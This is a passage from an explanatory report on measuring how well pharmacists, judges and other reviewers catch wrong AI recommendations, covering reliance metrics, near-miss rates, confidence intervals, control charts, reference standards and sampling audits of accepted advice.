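Lee's "AI-harm" measure is meant to count the correct decisions that the AI turned into wrong ones. It has the same flaw as AI-help, because its formula ignores whether the advice was right. In the example it would count 82 cases. In 42 of them the tool agreed with the pharmacist's correct dose and the pharmacist changed it anyway, so it would be odd to blame the tool's advice for those.

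Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, does not distinguish between two problems. People may follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they may follow it about the right amount but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues define reliance as the share of disagreements between the person and the AI in which the person follows the AI.

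In the example, leaving aside the 80 orders that both got wrong, the pharmacists and the tool disagreed on 820 orders, and the tool was right on 500 of them. The pharmacists followed it on 390 orders, rightly on 350 and wrongly on 40, whereas someone who could always tell which dose was right would have followed it on 500. The pharmacists made 190 errors. If they had followed the tool the same 390 times but always chosen the right cases, they would still have made 110. So 110 errors come from following the tool too seldom and 80 from following it in the wrong places. Guo and colleagues call the first kind of loss "reliance loss" and the second "discrimination loss". They measure both by the payoff from each decision, compared with the best a rational person could do with the available information, which usually still includes some errors.

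People who misjudge how accurate the AI is may need to see its accuracy figures, while people who know its accuracy but don't examine the case may need better incentives or a procedure that makes them stop and think. The pharmacists' accept-on-wrong figure of 22.5% would suggest that they trust the tool too much, but on the 820 disagreements they more often erred by trusting it too little.

Most of the evidence for all these measures comes from the laboratory. In 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and seven studies used a simulated AI. Ten studies used relative AI reliance, nine used relative self-reliance and 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions. They found no consensus on which measure to prefer.

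### Choosing a denominator

The same 300 near misses give very different rates depending on what the hospital divides them by. Suppose the pharmacists spent 2,000 hours reviewing orders that month.

| Denominator | Figure | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| all high-risk recommendations | 3% | how often a person had to rescue a decision | stays the same if the tool gets worse and staff miss more |
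| wrong recommendations | 75% | how well people catch the tool's errors | looks too high if nobody finds the escaped errors |
| overrides | 60% | how often an override was justified | rises if people override only glaring errors |
| hours of review | 15 per 100 hours | how often a pharmacist on duty catches an error | rises if the same staff review more orders |

Dividing near misses by overrides is convenient because the software can count overrides automatically, but it gives a higher rate to pharmacists who override only the most obvious errors. If the pharmacists stopped only the 100 most obvious errors and never changed a correct dose, every override would be a near miss. The hospital would report a rate of 100% even though 300 wrong doses went through.

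Hospitals usually measure event rates against time, often per 1,000 patient-days. This suits falls, which can happen at any hour, but for AI advice it mixes the tool's safety with how much people use it. A hospital that extends the tool from two wards to four will roughly double its near misses per patient-day, even if the tool and the staff perform as before. As'ad proposes matching the denominator to the work, using 10,000 doses in a pharmacy, 1,000 specimens in a laboratory and 1,000 units of blood in a transfusion service. The closest equivalent for AI is the number of recommendations.

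A hospital that can publish only two figures should probably choose the near-miss rate and the catch rate, because dividing the first by the second gives the AI error rate. Dividing the near-miss rate by the share of overrides that were justified gives only the override rate, which the software already records.

### How much of a change is chance

A small department has 400 high-risk recommendations in a month and 12 near misses. Its rate is 3%, the same as the large hospital's, but this estimate is much less certain. Even with the same tool and staff, the department could easily have had 8 or 17 near misses.

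A confidence interval puts a range around the rate. For rare events a common choice is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that would make the observed count reasonably unsurprising:

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here p̂ is the observed rate, n is the number of recommendations, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 12 near misses in 400, the interval runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. With 300 in 10,000, it runs from about 2.7% to 3.4%. The simpler textbook formula, the rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, gives 1.3% to 4.7% for the small department, which is too low at both ends.

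The catch rate is much less certain, because its denominator is only the number of errors. If 16 of the department's 400 recommendations were wrong and staff caught 12, the catch rate is 75%, with an interval from about 51% to 90%. Catch rates for individuals are nearly useless. A pharmacist who met eight wrong recommendations and caught six also has a 75% catch rate, but the interval runs from 41% to 93%, and a pharmacist who met none has no catch rate. Differences in a monthly ranking of pharmacists would therefore mostly be due to chance.

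Suppose the department has 20 near misses the next month, which raises its rate by two-thirds, from 3% to 5%. Chance could easily explain the rise, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.7 percentage points to a rise of 4.7. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 3% to 4%, a hospital would need about 5,300 recommendations in each period. The large hospital gets that many in about 16 days and the small department in just over a year.

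All these calculations assume that near misses occur independently. If 12 near misses come from one wrong entry in the tool's dosing table, they are closer to one event repeated 12 times, and the interval is too narrow. The interval also accounts only for chance variation. If the expert panel misjudged which doses were right, a larger sample would narrow the interval without correcting that error.

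### Control charts

Comparing each month with the one before produces frequent false alarms, because some months are high by chance and the months after them tend to be lower. Hospitals more often use a control chart, which plots the rate over time with a centre line at the long-run average and a limit on either side. According to *The I′-chart* (Anhøj, Taylor and Mohammed, 2026), control charts are meant to separate "common cause" variation, the ordinary fluctuation of a stable process, from "special cause" variation, which signals that something has changed.

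For events per unit of work, the usual version is the u-chart. As Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) derives it, the number of events in a stable process follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the average rate is ū and a given month has n recommendations, the standard deviation of that month's rate is the square root of ū/n, and the limits are three standard deviations from the centre:

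$$\bar u\pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar u}{n}}$$

With an average of 3% and 10,000 recommendations, the limits are about 2.5% and 3.5%, or 248 and 352 near misses. With 400 recommendations, they are 0.4% and 5.6%. A rate of 5% is therefore inside the limits in a month with 400 recommendations (20 near misses) but far outside them in a month with 10,000 (500 near misses). Strictly, a p-chart fits better, because a recommendation can produce at most one near miss, but at a rate of 3% its limits are almost identical.

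Limits that ignore the amount of work can produce false signals. Anhøj and colleagues plotted the monthly average of a blood-sugar measure at a Danish clinic for diabetic children. The average for April 2020, the first month of the Covid-19 lockdown, was above the upper limit. The clinic had seen far fewer patients than usual that month, and when the chart allowed for this, the average was within the limits.

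The Poisson limits get narrower as the monthly total grows, but real rates also vary for reasons the Poisson model leaves out, such as new junior doctors in August or more frail patients in winter. Statisticians call this extra variation overdispersion. With 10,000 recommendations a month, ordinary seasonal changes could put a point outside the limits several times a year. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals, several of which looked like outliers. After a correction for overdispersion, one stood out as worse than expected and one as better.

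David Laney, a statistical consultant, proposed the usual correction for control charts, which Mohammed and Laney, in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, presented to a medical readership. As *Using the Laney p' Control Chart for Monitoring COVID-19 Cases in Jordan* sets it out for proportions, it has four steps:

1. For each month, subtract the average rate from that month's rate and divide by the theoretical standard deviation. The result is a z-score.
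2. Find the absolute difference between each month's z-score and the one before.
3. Average these differences and divide by 1.128. The result, called sigma Z, estimates how much more the rate varies than the theory predicts.
4. Multiply the distance from the centre line to each limit by sigma Z.

Minitab's *Overdispersion and underdispersion* notes that the chart needs no adjustment if sigma Z is 1. Suppose the hospital's z-scores change by an average of 2.26 from month to month. Sigma Z is then about 2, and the limits widen from 2.5% and 3.5% to roughly 2% and 4%. A month with 360 near misses would be a signal on the ordinary chart but falls within the limits on the corrected one.

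The correction treats past variation as normal, whatever caused it. If the rate has swung because the tool is bad at one family of drugs that doctors order in bursts, the wider limits will hide that problem. A large sigma Z is therefore a reason to chart the case classes separately before accepting the wider limits. Anhøj and colleagues propose a newer chart, the I′-chart, which estimates variation directly from the month-to-month changes and adjusts it for the amount of work. Its limits matched Laney's in their simulations, but the team calls the evaluation preliminary because most of the simulated processes were stable.

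Control charts are also slow to detect change. Anhøj and colleagues warn that the charts are insensitive to small or gradual shifts, and that their limits are less reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 points. A monthly chart would take about two years to reach that number, and the manufacturer may well have replaced the tool by then.

If the pharmacists' catch rate falls from 75% to 65% while the tool stays the same, near misses fall from 300 a month to 260, which is inside even the uncorrected limits, and escaped errors rise from 100 to 140. Many hospitals add a rule for runs to detect such shifts. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a project to improve the choice of intravenous fluids at three hospital sites, used a Laney chart and looked for eight consecutive points on one side of the centre line, together with a plausible reason for the change. That rule would probably detect the fall in the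 pharmacists' catch rate after eight months, by which time about 320 additional wrong doses would have gone through. A hospital that can estimate the catch rate should chart it too.

### As'ad's three-level framework

As'ad combines rates, control charts, severity and follow-up in one framework for hospitals. The framework covers all kinds of near misses and has no special provision for AI advice. A hospital starts at the framework's first level and moves up as its data and staff allow.

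At the first level, the hospital calculates near misses per 1,000 patient-days and the ratio of near misses to harmful incidents, and tracks the rate on a u-chart, with Laney's correction if needed. At the second level, each department uses its own denominator and chart. As'ad advises comparing each department with its own past, because a league table could set departments against each other. Departments with few events pool their data by quarter. The third level adds a severity-weighted index, measures of whether the hospital acted on what it found, and a comparison with harm figures and staff surveys.

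For AI advice, the ratio of near misses to harmful incidents can distinguish the two months that had the same near-miss rate. Suppose one escaped error in 20 harms a patient. The month with 300 near misses and 100 escaped errors has five harmful incidents, a ratio of 60 to 1. The month with 300 near misses and 700 escaped errors has 35, a ratio of about 9 to 1. The ratio is useful only if staff find the harm and trace it to the dose. Voluntary reports can make it meaningless, and As'ad cites estimates that they capture as few as 5% to 10% of incidents, with near misses especially underrepresented.

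As'ad also gives a table for interpreting trends. If near misses rise while harm falls or stays flat, the table suggests that staff are intercepting and reporting more, and recommends reinforcing the defences. For AI advice, this could be a dangerous mistake. Suppose the tool's error rate rises from 4% to 6% and pharmacists still catch 75% of errors. Near misses rise from 300 to 450 a month, and escaped errors from 100 to 150. If one escaped error in 50 causes harm that anyone notices, harmful incidents rise from two a month to three, a change nobody could distinguish from chance. Someone using the table would credit the staff with an improvement when the tool's error rate had risen by half. As'ad recommends checking the denominators and the control chart before accepting this interpretation, but neither check would show that the extra near misses came from the tool.

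To calculate the severity index, the hospital adds up the severity scores of its near misses. In As'ad's example, a minor near miss scores 1 point, a moderate one 2, a major one 3 and a catastrophic one 5. If a quarter had 10 near misses, of which five were minor, three moderate, one major and one catastrophic, the index would be 5 + 6 + 3 + 5 = 19.

As'ad describes the scale as ordinal, meaning that the categories have an order but no fixed distance between them. Adding the scores treats one catastrophic near miss as equal to five minor ones, and the scale provides no basis for that. This matters if different numbers in the same order would change the hospital's conclusion. For example, a quarter with 20 minor near misses and nothing worse scores 20, so it looks slightly worse than As'ad's quarter, which scores 19 but included a near miss that could have killed someone. If a catastrophic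 near miss counted for 10 points instead of 5, As'ad's quarter would score 24 and the order would reverse. Because the ranking depends on the choice of numbers, the sum is unsound as a measure of risk.

The hospital can avoid the problem by reporting how many near misses reached each level or higher. As'ad's quarter had 10 near misses at minor or above, five at moderate or above, two at major or above and one catastrophic. The other quarter had 20 minor near misses and none more serious. If one quarter has higher counts at every level, it is worse under any weights that increase with severity. Neither quarter does here, so the hospital has to decide how much minor near misses matter compared with catastrophic ones. Weights can be defensible if they represent something measurable, such as the probability and cost of harm. The index is also a total, so it grows with the number of patients,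 and As'ad did not test whether reviewers agree on the scores.

The framework's "learning yield" measures whether the hospital acted. At 90 days, the hospital divides the number of corrective actions it has carried out by the number of near misses. At 180 days, it divides the number of actions still in place by the number carried out. In the invented quarter, the hospital carries out three actions for 10 near misses (30%), and two of the three are still in place at 180 days (67%). As'ad says the figures show only whether the hospital responded, not whether the response reduced harm.

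The 90-day measure fits software badly. If all 300 near misses in the worked example came from one wrong entry in the tool's dosing table, a single correction would address them all, but the formula would give a yield of 1 in 300. As'ad's wording, the proportion of near misses that led to an action, would give 100%. That wording is the better guide for AI tools because one repair can remove a whole class of errors.

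As'ad built the framework from the literature and official guidance, and demonstrated it only on the invented quarter. That quarter has just 10 near misses, but As'ad says the third level is most informative with at least several dozen. No hospital results yet show whether managers who use the framework make better decisions.

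## Establishing that a recommendation was wrong

In the worked month, the hospital knew the right dose for each of its 10,000 orders. In practice, someone has to establish the right dose from a later outcome, a test or an expert's judgement. Whichever they use is the reference standard, and the near-miss rate, the catch rate and the AI error rate all depend on it.

### Why an override does not prove an error

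A log may show that the tool proposed one dose and the pharmacist entered another, but not which was right. The closest evidence on how often overrides are justified comes from older hospital software, which uses fixed rules to warn prescribers about allergies, drug interactions and doses. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts. Prescribers overrode 46% to 96% of the alerts. Reviewers judged 29% to 100% of the overrides appropriate, and for drug interactions alone the range was 0% to 95%. If a hospital counted every override as a software error, the share it got right could therefore range from almost none to almost all, depending on the alert.

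An "appropriate" override also doesn't establish that the software was wrong. In these studies, a prescriber who overrode a dose alert and gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" could count as acting appropriately. The alert may have been correct about the risk, and a case where the prescriber accepted that risk and planned for it isn't a near miss.

Accepting a recommendation doesn't prove it right either. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reviewed 382 alerts about 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, and found only 28 clinically relevant. Doctors had not overridden 182 of the 382, so at least 154 of those were not clinically relevant.

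### Four reference standards

A hospital can choose among four kinds of reference standard, and each goes wrong in its own way.

| Reference standard | Example | Delay | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| later outcome | whether the patient recovers | days to years | low per case if records exist, but follow-up is long | mistakes luck for good or bad advice |
| definitive test | a biopsy of a suspicious area on a scan | hours to weeks | often high, and the test may carry risk | misses errors in cases nobody thought worth testing |
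| blinded expert panel | two pharmacists work out the dose from the chart | days to weeks | expert time on every case | repeats habits the experts share, or lacks facts the chart omits |
| rule check | software compares the dose with a guideline limit | seconds | low once somebody has written the rules | flags harmless exceptions and passes errors within the limit |

Later outcomes are the most convincing evidence to outsiders but the slowest to arrive, and they can mislead in single cases. A patient can die after the right dose of morphine or survive the wrong one. The tool may also be out of use by the time the outcomes are known. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial of bail recommendations in Wisconsin that enrolled cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A two-year follow-up came next, and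 the summary is dated January 2024, four years after the last case was enrolled.

A definitive test is the fastest way to establish that a recommendation was wrong, but no such test exists for most dose recommendations. When a test does exist, doctors tend to order it for patients who already look ill, so if a program wrongly clears a scan and the radiologist agrees, probably nobody takes a biopsy.

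A rule check is easy enough to run on every order, but rules can be a poor standard for judging errors. Only 28 of the 382 rule-based alerts were relevant, so a hospital that scored an AI tool against the same rules would have recorded many false errors. A rule check can also miss real errors. If the tool and the checker use the same faulty dosing table, the check will not catch the wrong dose.

For many of the decisions in this field, the remaining option is a panel of reviewers. In *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of warnings about drugs that can damage the kidneys, a researcher extracted the relevant facts on 300 overrides from patient records, an attending physician reviewed each case, and a third reviewer helped settle disagreements. The study reports a kappa of 0.93. Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond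 what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Poly and colleagues found values from 0.79 to 0.97 across their studies. These values are high, but kappa measures only agreement, and two experts trained in the same hospital can make the same mistake.

A hospital needs to apply whichever standard it picks to accepted recommendations as well as overridden ones. If a panel examines the overrides and a rule check covers everything else, the catch rate will partly measure the difference between the panel and the rules.

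### What the panel sees

Reviewers in the alert studies usually judged the prescriber's stated reason, so they knew both the alert and the decision. That is a sensible way to judge whether the prescriber behaved reasonably, but a weak way to find out whether the software was right, because knowing the alert or the decision can bias the reviewer towards it.

In the worked month, pharmacists caught 300 of the tool's 400 errors, accepted 90 and replaced 10 with another wrong dose. They also changed 192 correct recommendations to wrong doses. Suppose the panel sees the tool's dose and, on a fifth of the tool's errors, is wrongly persuaded that the dose was right. It now finds 320 errors, and near misses fall from 300 to 240. The panel counts the other 60 as wrong overrides, because it thinks the pharmacist changed a correct dose. The catch rate stays at 75%, so it doesn't reveal the panel's mistakes.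 But the panel would count 334 wrong final decisions, against 320 if the pharmacists had accepted every recommendation. Review would therefore seem to have added 14 errors, when it actually removed 108.

Suppose instead that the panel sees the final dose and sides with the pharmacist in a third of the cases where the pharmacist was wrong. Leaving aside the ten failed corrections, the panel counts 64 wrong overrides as near misses and fails to count 30 accepted errors. It therefore finds 364 near misses among 434 errors, a catch rate of 84% instead of 75%. The published work on alerts does not appear to measure how large these effects are for a panel reviewing AI dose recommendations, so the fractions here are guesses, though the directions of the effects are easier to predict.

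To judge the doses without hindsight, the panel sees only the chart as it stood when the tool made its recommendation, with the tool's dose and the final dose removed. The panel writes down the range of acceptable doses, and somebody else checks whether the two doses fall within it. If the chart included a nurse's later note that "the dose was reduced", the panel could infer that the original dose had been judged too high.

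A blinded panel working from the chart could mark a justified override as a mistake, because it doesn't know what the pharmacist may have learned by phoning the doctor or speaking to the patient. One way to address this is to record the panel's blinded judgement first, then reveal the pharmacist's reason and let the panel revise its answer, keeping both versions.

### The missing outcome after an override

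When a pharmacist changes 50 mg of morphine to 5 mg, nobody learns what 50 mg would have done to that patient. Pharmacology makes the effect of a tenfold overdose nearly certain, but for many other decisions there is no comparable knowledge of what the rejected recommendation would have caused.

Bail is the standard example of the selective labels problem, in which earlier human decisions determine which cases get an outcome, or "label". If a tool recommends releasing an arrested person and the judge demands money instead, nobody will find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released without conditions. If the tool recommends money bail and the judge releases the person, the court later sees whether a new arrest follows. Observed outcomes can therefore confirm near misses in which the tool was too harsh, but not those in which it was too lenient.

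Medicine has the same gap. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, treatment decisions determine which patients have an observed recovery outcome. The researchers score predictions in the usual way when the outcome is certain, and otherwise use experts' guesses of what would have happened, which they call imperfect but clinically meaningful. A hospital could do the same with near misses, provided it reported the two groups of cases separately.

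Statistical adjustment can fill in the missing outcomes only under assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the two usual ones. Among cases with the same recorded facts, the human's choice must be unrelated to what would have happened, and every type of case must have some chance of being decided either way. A judge who notices that a defendant is drunk or frightened breaks the first assumption if the file doesn't record it. Yet one of the main reasons to have a person check the advice is to notice such things.

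### The Dane County bail trial

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, is the clearest example of what a study can still learn when some outcomes are missing. The judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of the cases, so nobody saw what those people would have done if released without a deposit. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) published a first analysis in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), including Imai, reanalysed slightly updated data with a new method in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

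The tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), is a scoring formula rather than a learning system. It uses a person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation, either cash bail or a "signature bond", which means release without a deposit. In the trial, the judge made every decision but saw the recommendation in only a randomly chosen half of hearings.

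Ben-Michael and colleagues call a decision wrong if the judge grants a signature bond and the person commits a new crime, or if the judge imposes bail on someone who would not have offended if released. The court can count only the first kind of error, so neither group's total error rate is known.

The difference between the groups is still measurable. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, of whom 700 would commit no crime if released. Without the recommendation, the judge releases 560 of the 700 and imposes unnecessary bail on 140. With it, the judge releases 580 and imposes unnecessary bail on 120. The researchers see only the 560 and the 580. But randomisation makes the unseen 700 the same in both groups, apart from chance, so the 20 extra safe releases must mean 20 fewer unnecessary bails. The answer would be 20 if the hidden number were 650 or 800:

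$$\text{change in unnecessary bail}=-\,\text{change in safe releases}$$

The method requires that a recommendation affect the arrested person only through the judge's decision, and that it not change the judge's decisions in other cases. To make the second condition more plausible, the researchers used only first arrests, which gave them 1,891 cases.

The study found no statistically significant improvement in the judge's decisions when the recommendation was visible, either overall or for each kind of error, and describes its estimates as relatively precise. The judge did agree with the recommendation slightly more often when it was visible, by about 5.6 percentage points. The study also compared the judge with the formula acting alone. Nobody had tested that arrangement, so the data gave only a range of possible results, but the range was enough to show that the formula would have imposed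 more unnecessary bail. The study presents these results as an illustration because the data were interim and covered about 40% of enrolled cases.

In Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 draft of the paper, the judge saw the recommendation in 948 cases and departed from it in 232, granting a signature bond against advice 162 times and imposing bail against advice 70 times. Only the 162 can be checked against later arrests, so any near-miss count would be uncertain by up to 70. In the 943 cases where the judge did not see the recommendation, the decision still differed from it 284 times, or 30%. A log that recorded both the decision and the recommendation would list these as overrides too.

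According to Griffin and colleagues' summary, the trial's final results agree with the interim analysis. Decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations, but 28% of people in the group with the tool committed a new crime, compared with 27% in the other group, a difference within chance. Griffin and colleagues suspect this is because the tool separated high from low risk poorly and bail itself rarely deterred anyone. They estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision and not under another.

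The reference standard behind that estimate also has a weakness. It counts imposing bail on someone who would offend either way as a correct decision, although bail does not prevent the offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge that the correct decision may depend on what would happen under both decisions, and that measuring this needs stronger assumptions.

Other researchers estimate the missing outcomes by comparing strict and lenient judges who receive similar cases, since lenient judges' releases give some evidence about people whom strict judges would have held. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, also studied bail with a quasi-experimental method. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than random. The working-paper version also reports that the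 other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. In Dane County, the judge did better than the formula at avoiding unnecessary bail. These findings may both be true, since the tools and courts differ, but together they rule out any general presumption that the person who overrode the advice was right.

### Orders that clinicians cancel and place again

Hospital ordering systems offer a way to find some caught errors without asking a panel about every case. The retract-and-reorder measure searches the computer's record of who did what for a particular sequence:

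1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

When a clinician cancels an order and soon places it for another patient, the clinician most likely had the wrong patient's chart open and noticed. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, extend this idea to orders that are cancelled and placed again for the same patient with one element changed, such as the dose, route or frequency. Their initial time limits for these are 30 minutes to cancel and 10 to reorder. In one year, clinicians in their health system placed 21.4 million orders and cancelled 385,965 within 30 minutes. About 3% of the cancelled orders fitted the wrong-patient pattern, and 29% were reordered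 with something changed.

The sequence is only a sign of an error, so the researchers check each event with the clinician involved. A program searches for new events every 30 minutes. A researcher phones the clinician within six hours and asks open questions about what happened, without suggesting that anyone made a mistake. Two clinicians then independently classify the event as the intended type of error or a false alarm, and a third settles disagreements. Doubtful cases count as false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of investigated events confirmed as the intended type of error.

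For the original wrong-patient measure, Garrod, Fox and Rutter (2023), in *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry*, give a value of 76.2%. The 2026 framework gives preliminary values only for orders with the wrong frequency. They run from 84% to 90%, depending on the time windows:

| Cancelled within | Reordered within | Confirmed errors | Positive predictive value | Events in 6.2 million orders | Sample needed for a trial |
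|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2 minutes | 72 of 80 | 90% | 5,643 | 129,720 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 98 of 116 | 84% | 8,560 | 98,958 |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 130 of 151 | 86% | 13,186 | 61,472 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the windows may not differ in accuracy, but they find different numbers of events. Spector and colleagues preferred the widest window because a trial of a preventive measure would then need less than half the sample it would need with the narrowest.

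Recognisable causes of false alarms include a laboratory result that arrives after the first order, a pharmacy that stocks a different strength, and a clinician who cancels a duplicate and then happens to order the same thing for another patient. The researchers rewrite the search to remove patterns like these, for example by ignoring a 40 mg order that is cancelled and replaced by two of 20 mg. The size of a change also helps distinguish false alarms from errors. An insulin order changed from 29 units to 30 may reflect what the pharmacy had, but a change from 3 to 30 is probably a corrected error.

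Researchers can then use the measure to test safety changes. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found 944 wrong-patient events in 3.4 million ordering sessions at a children's hospital system. The odds of an event were 40% lower when the chart showed the patient's photograph. If the 76% rate of real errors held there, about 720 of the 944 events were real errors.

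An equivalent for AI advice would search for cases where a clinician accepts a recommendation, cancels it within minutes and enters something else for the same patient. It would find the second pharmacist from the earlier example, who signed for 50 mg and then reconsidered. It would miss immediate rejections and errors that nobody noticed.

A search for accepted recommendations that were later reversed would need its own validation, because the published values describe orders that people wrote themselves. A clinician might accept a recommendation by misclicking, and reversing it would then correct the clinician's error rather than the tool's. The interviewer would have to ask whether this had happened, and a blinded panel would have to confirm that the dose was wrong, since the clinician can only report having believed it was. The existing search also excludes computer-generated orders,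 so a hospital that reused it unchanged might miss the orders it was looking for.

Asking clinicians to pick a reason from a menu is a poor substitute for the interview. Garrod and colleagues describe a study of medication orders that clinicians had marked "void". About 93% of these orders were errors, but the reason the clinician selected was accurate only about 70% of the time.

### When the reference standard is wrong

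Even a careful panel makes mistakes, and a low rate of them can distort the count of AI errors because correct recommendations far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose the panel finds all 400 of the tool's errors in the worked month but also marks 2% of the 9,600 correct recommendations as wrong. That adds 192 false errors (coincidentally also the number of wrong overrides), for a total of 592. The AI error rate then appears to be 5.9% instead of 4%, and almost a third of the listed errors are correct recommendations.

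The effect on the catch rate is larger. If the false errors are spread evenly across the correct doses, about 188 fall on doses that pharmacists accepted and four on doses that they wrongly changed. The hospital would count 304 near misses out of 592 errors, a catch rate of 51% instead of 75%, and might retrain pharmacists who had done nothing wrong. If a panel that could see the final decisions placed all 192 on doses that pharmacists had wrongly changed, the rate would be 83%.

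Missed errors matter less than false ones, since a panel that missed 10% of the real errors would leave out only 40. As the tool improves, false errors make up a larger share of those the panel reports. With a tool that is wrong 1% of the time, the same panel would find 100 real errors and wrongly count 198 correct recommendations as errors.

A hospital that knows how often its panel marks correct recommendations as wrong (the false-marking rate) can adjust the observed error rate. If the panel misses no real errors, the true rate is the observed rate minus the false-marking rate, divided by one minus the false-marking rate. In this example, (5.92% − 2%) ÷ 98% recovers the true rate of 4%. The adjustment doesn't identify which cases were falsely marked, so it can't correct the catch rate or a list of cases for a safety meeting.

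A second blinded panel can review the 592 marked cases, which is far less work than reviewing all 10,000 again. If the second panel makes mistakes at the same rate as the first but independently, only about four of the 192 false errors will remain. Kappa partly indicates whether false errors are common. Two reviewers who each wrongly marked a different random 2% of orders would agree on 96% of them, yet their kappa would be only about 0.66. But if both followed the same outdated guideline, they would agree perfectly, and all 192 false errors would stay on the list.

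## Estimating the wrong recommendations that nobody caught or recorded

If the panel judges only the 502 overrides in the worked month, it will find the 300 near misses and the 10 failed corrections but none of the 90 wrong doses that pharmacists accepted. Few hospitals have enough expert time to judge all 10,000 orders, so most have to estimate how many wrong doses were accepted.

Some missed errors come to light on their own, though often late and by accident. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes are costly, describes a court filing that cited non-existent cases. Neither the lawyer who filed it nor the trial court noticed, and the court relied on the cases in an order that was overturned only on appeal. Patients detected 50% of the 19,550 dispensing errors that Finnish community pharmacies reported between 2015 and 2020, relatives 7% and pharmacy staff 30%,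 according to *Trends in dispensing errors reported in Finnish community pharmacies in 2015–2020*. Patients can see that a box differs from last month's, but few could tell that a dose is slightly too high for their kidneys.

Rare errors are also hard to detect from a small number of cases. *Flow-by-Flow* cites a finding that 1.47% of clinical summaries written by language models contained invented statements. At that rate, a doctor who carefully checked 50 summaries would have almost an even chance of finding no invented statements, while a hospital that produced 10,000 summaries would have about 147 that contained them.

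### Auditing accepted recommendations

The most direct way to estimate these errors is to have the blinded panel judge a random sample of accepted recommendations. In the example month, the panel reviews 500 of the hospital's 9,498 accepted orders and finds five wrong doses, or 1%, which implies about 95 escaped errors among all accepted orders. Adding the 300 near misses and 10 failed corrections gives about 405 wrong recommendations, so the estimated catch rate is 300 out of 405, or 74%.

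These estimates happen to be close to the true values of 90 accepted errors and a 75% catch rate, but they rest on only five errors. The Wilson interval for five in 500 runs from about 0.4% to 2.3%, which means 41 to 220 accepted errors and a catch rate of about 57% to 85%. If the panel judged four times as many orders (2,000) and found 20 errors, the ranges would shrink by roughly half, to between 62 and 146 accepted errors and a catch rate of 66% to 81%.

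The panel also inflates this estimate when it marks correct doses as wrong. If it did so for 1% of them, it would add about five false errors to the five real ones and double the estimate of escapes.

The hospital may want to examine a larger share of its riskiest orders, which is sound as long as it scales up the errors in each group separately. If 1,498 of the accepted orders are for opioids and 8,000 are for other drugs, the panel could judge 250 of each. Four errors in the opioid sample imply 24 among all the opioid orders, and one error in the other sample implies 32 among the rest, for a total of 56. Pooling the two samples would again give five errors in 500, and the hospital would wrongly estimate 95.

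An audit that finds nothing still gives an upper limit. If a share p of accepted orders were wrong, the chance of drawing n orders without finding an error would be (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives a simple approximation, known as the rule of three:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If the panel finds no errors in 500 orders, the hospital can be 95% confident that the share of orders with errors is below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. That means at most 57 errors escaped, and the catch rate is at least about 82%. A small audit that finds no errors is weak evidence that few escaped. After 30 orders without an error, the limit is 10%, or about 950 escaped errors. An audit of 100 orders in the example month would find no errors 39% of the time, even though 90 wrong doses escaped.

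*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of agreements for a slightly different purpose, to detect rubber-stamping, or approval without real review. The audit can do this only if the tool makes enough mistakes. If the pharmacists had accepted everything unread, the audit in the worked month would have found about 20 errors instead of five. With a tool that is wrong once in 1,000 orders, the audit would probably find none, so it could not distinguish unread approval from careful checking.

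An audit also finds only the errors its auditors are able and willing to look for. Pharmacists at a Chinese centre that prepares intravenous drugs rechecked prescriptions that review software had already approved. *The impact of pharmacist oriented mode on risk control* reports that they judged 94 of 39,798 improper under the usual arrangement and 400 of 39,810 under a new one that gave pharmacists a larger role. If the two sets of prescriptions were equally faulty, the usual check caught at most about a quarter of the improper ones, so relying on it would have made the software look safer than it was.

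### Planting errors on purpose

An audit can only find mistakes the tool has already made. A hospital can instead insert recommendations it knows to be wrong, called seeded errors, and count how many the reviewers catch. Airports have long tested baggage screening this way.

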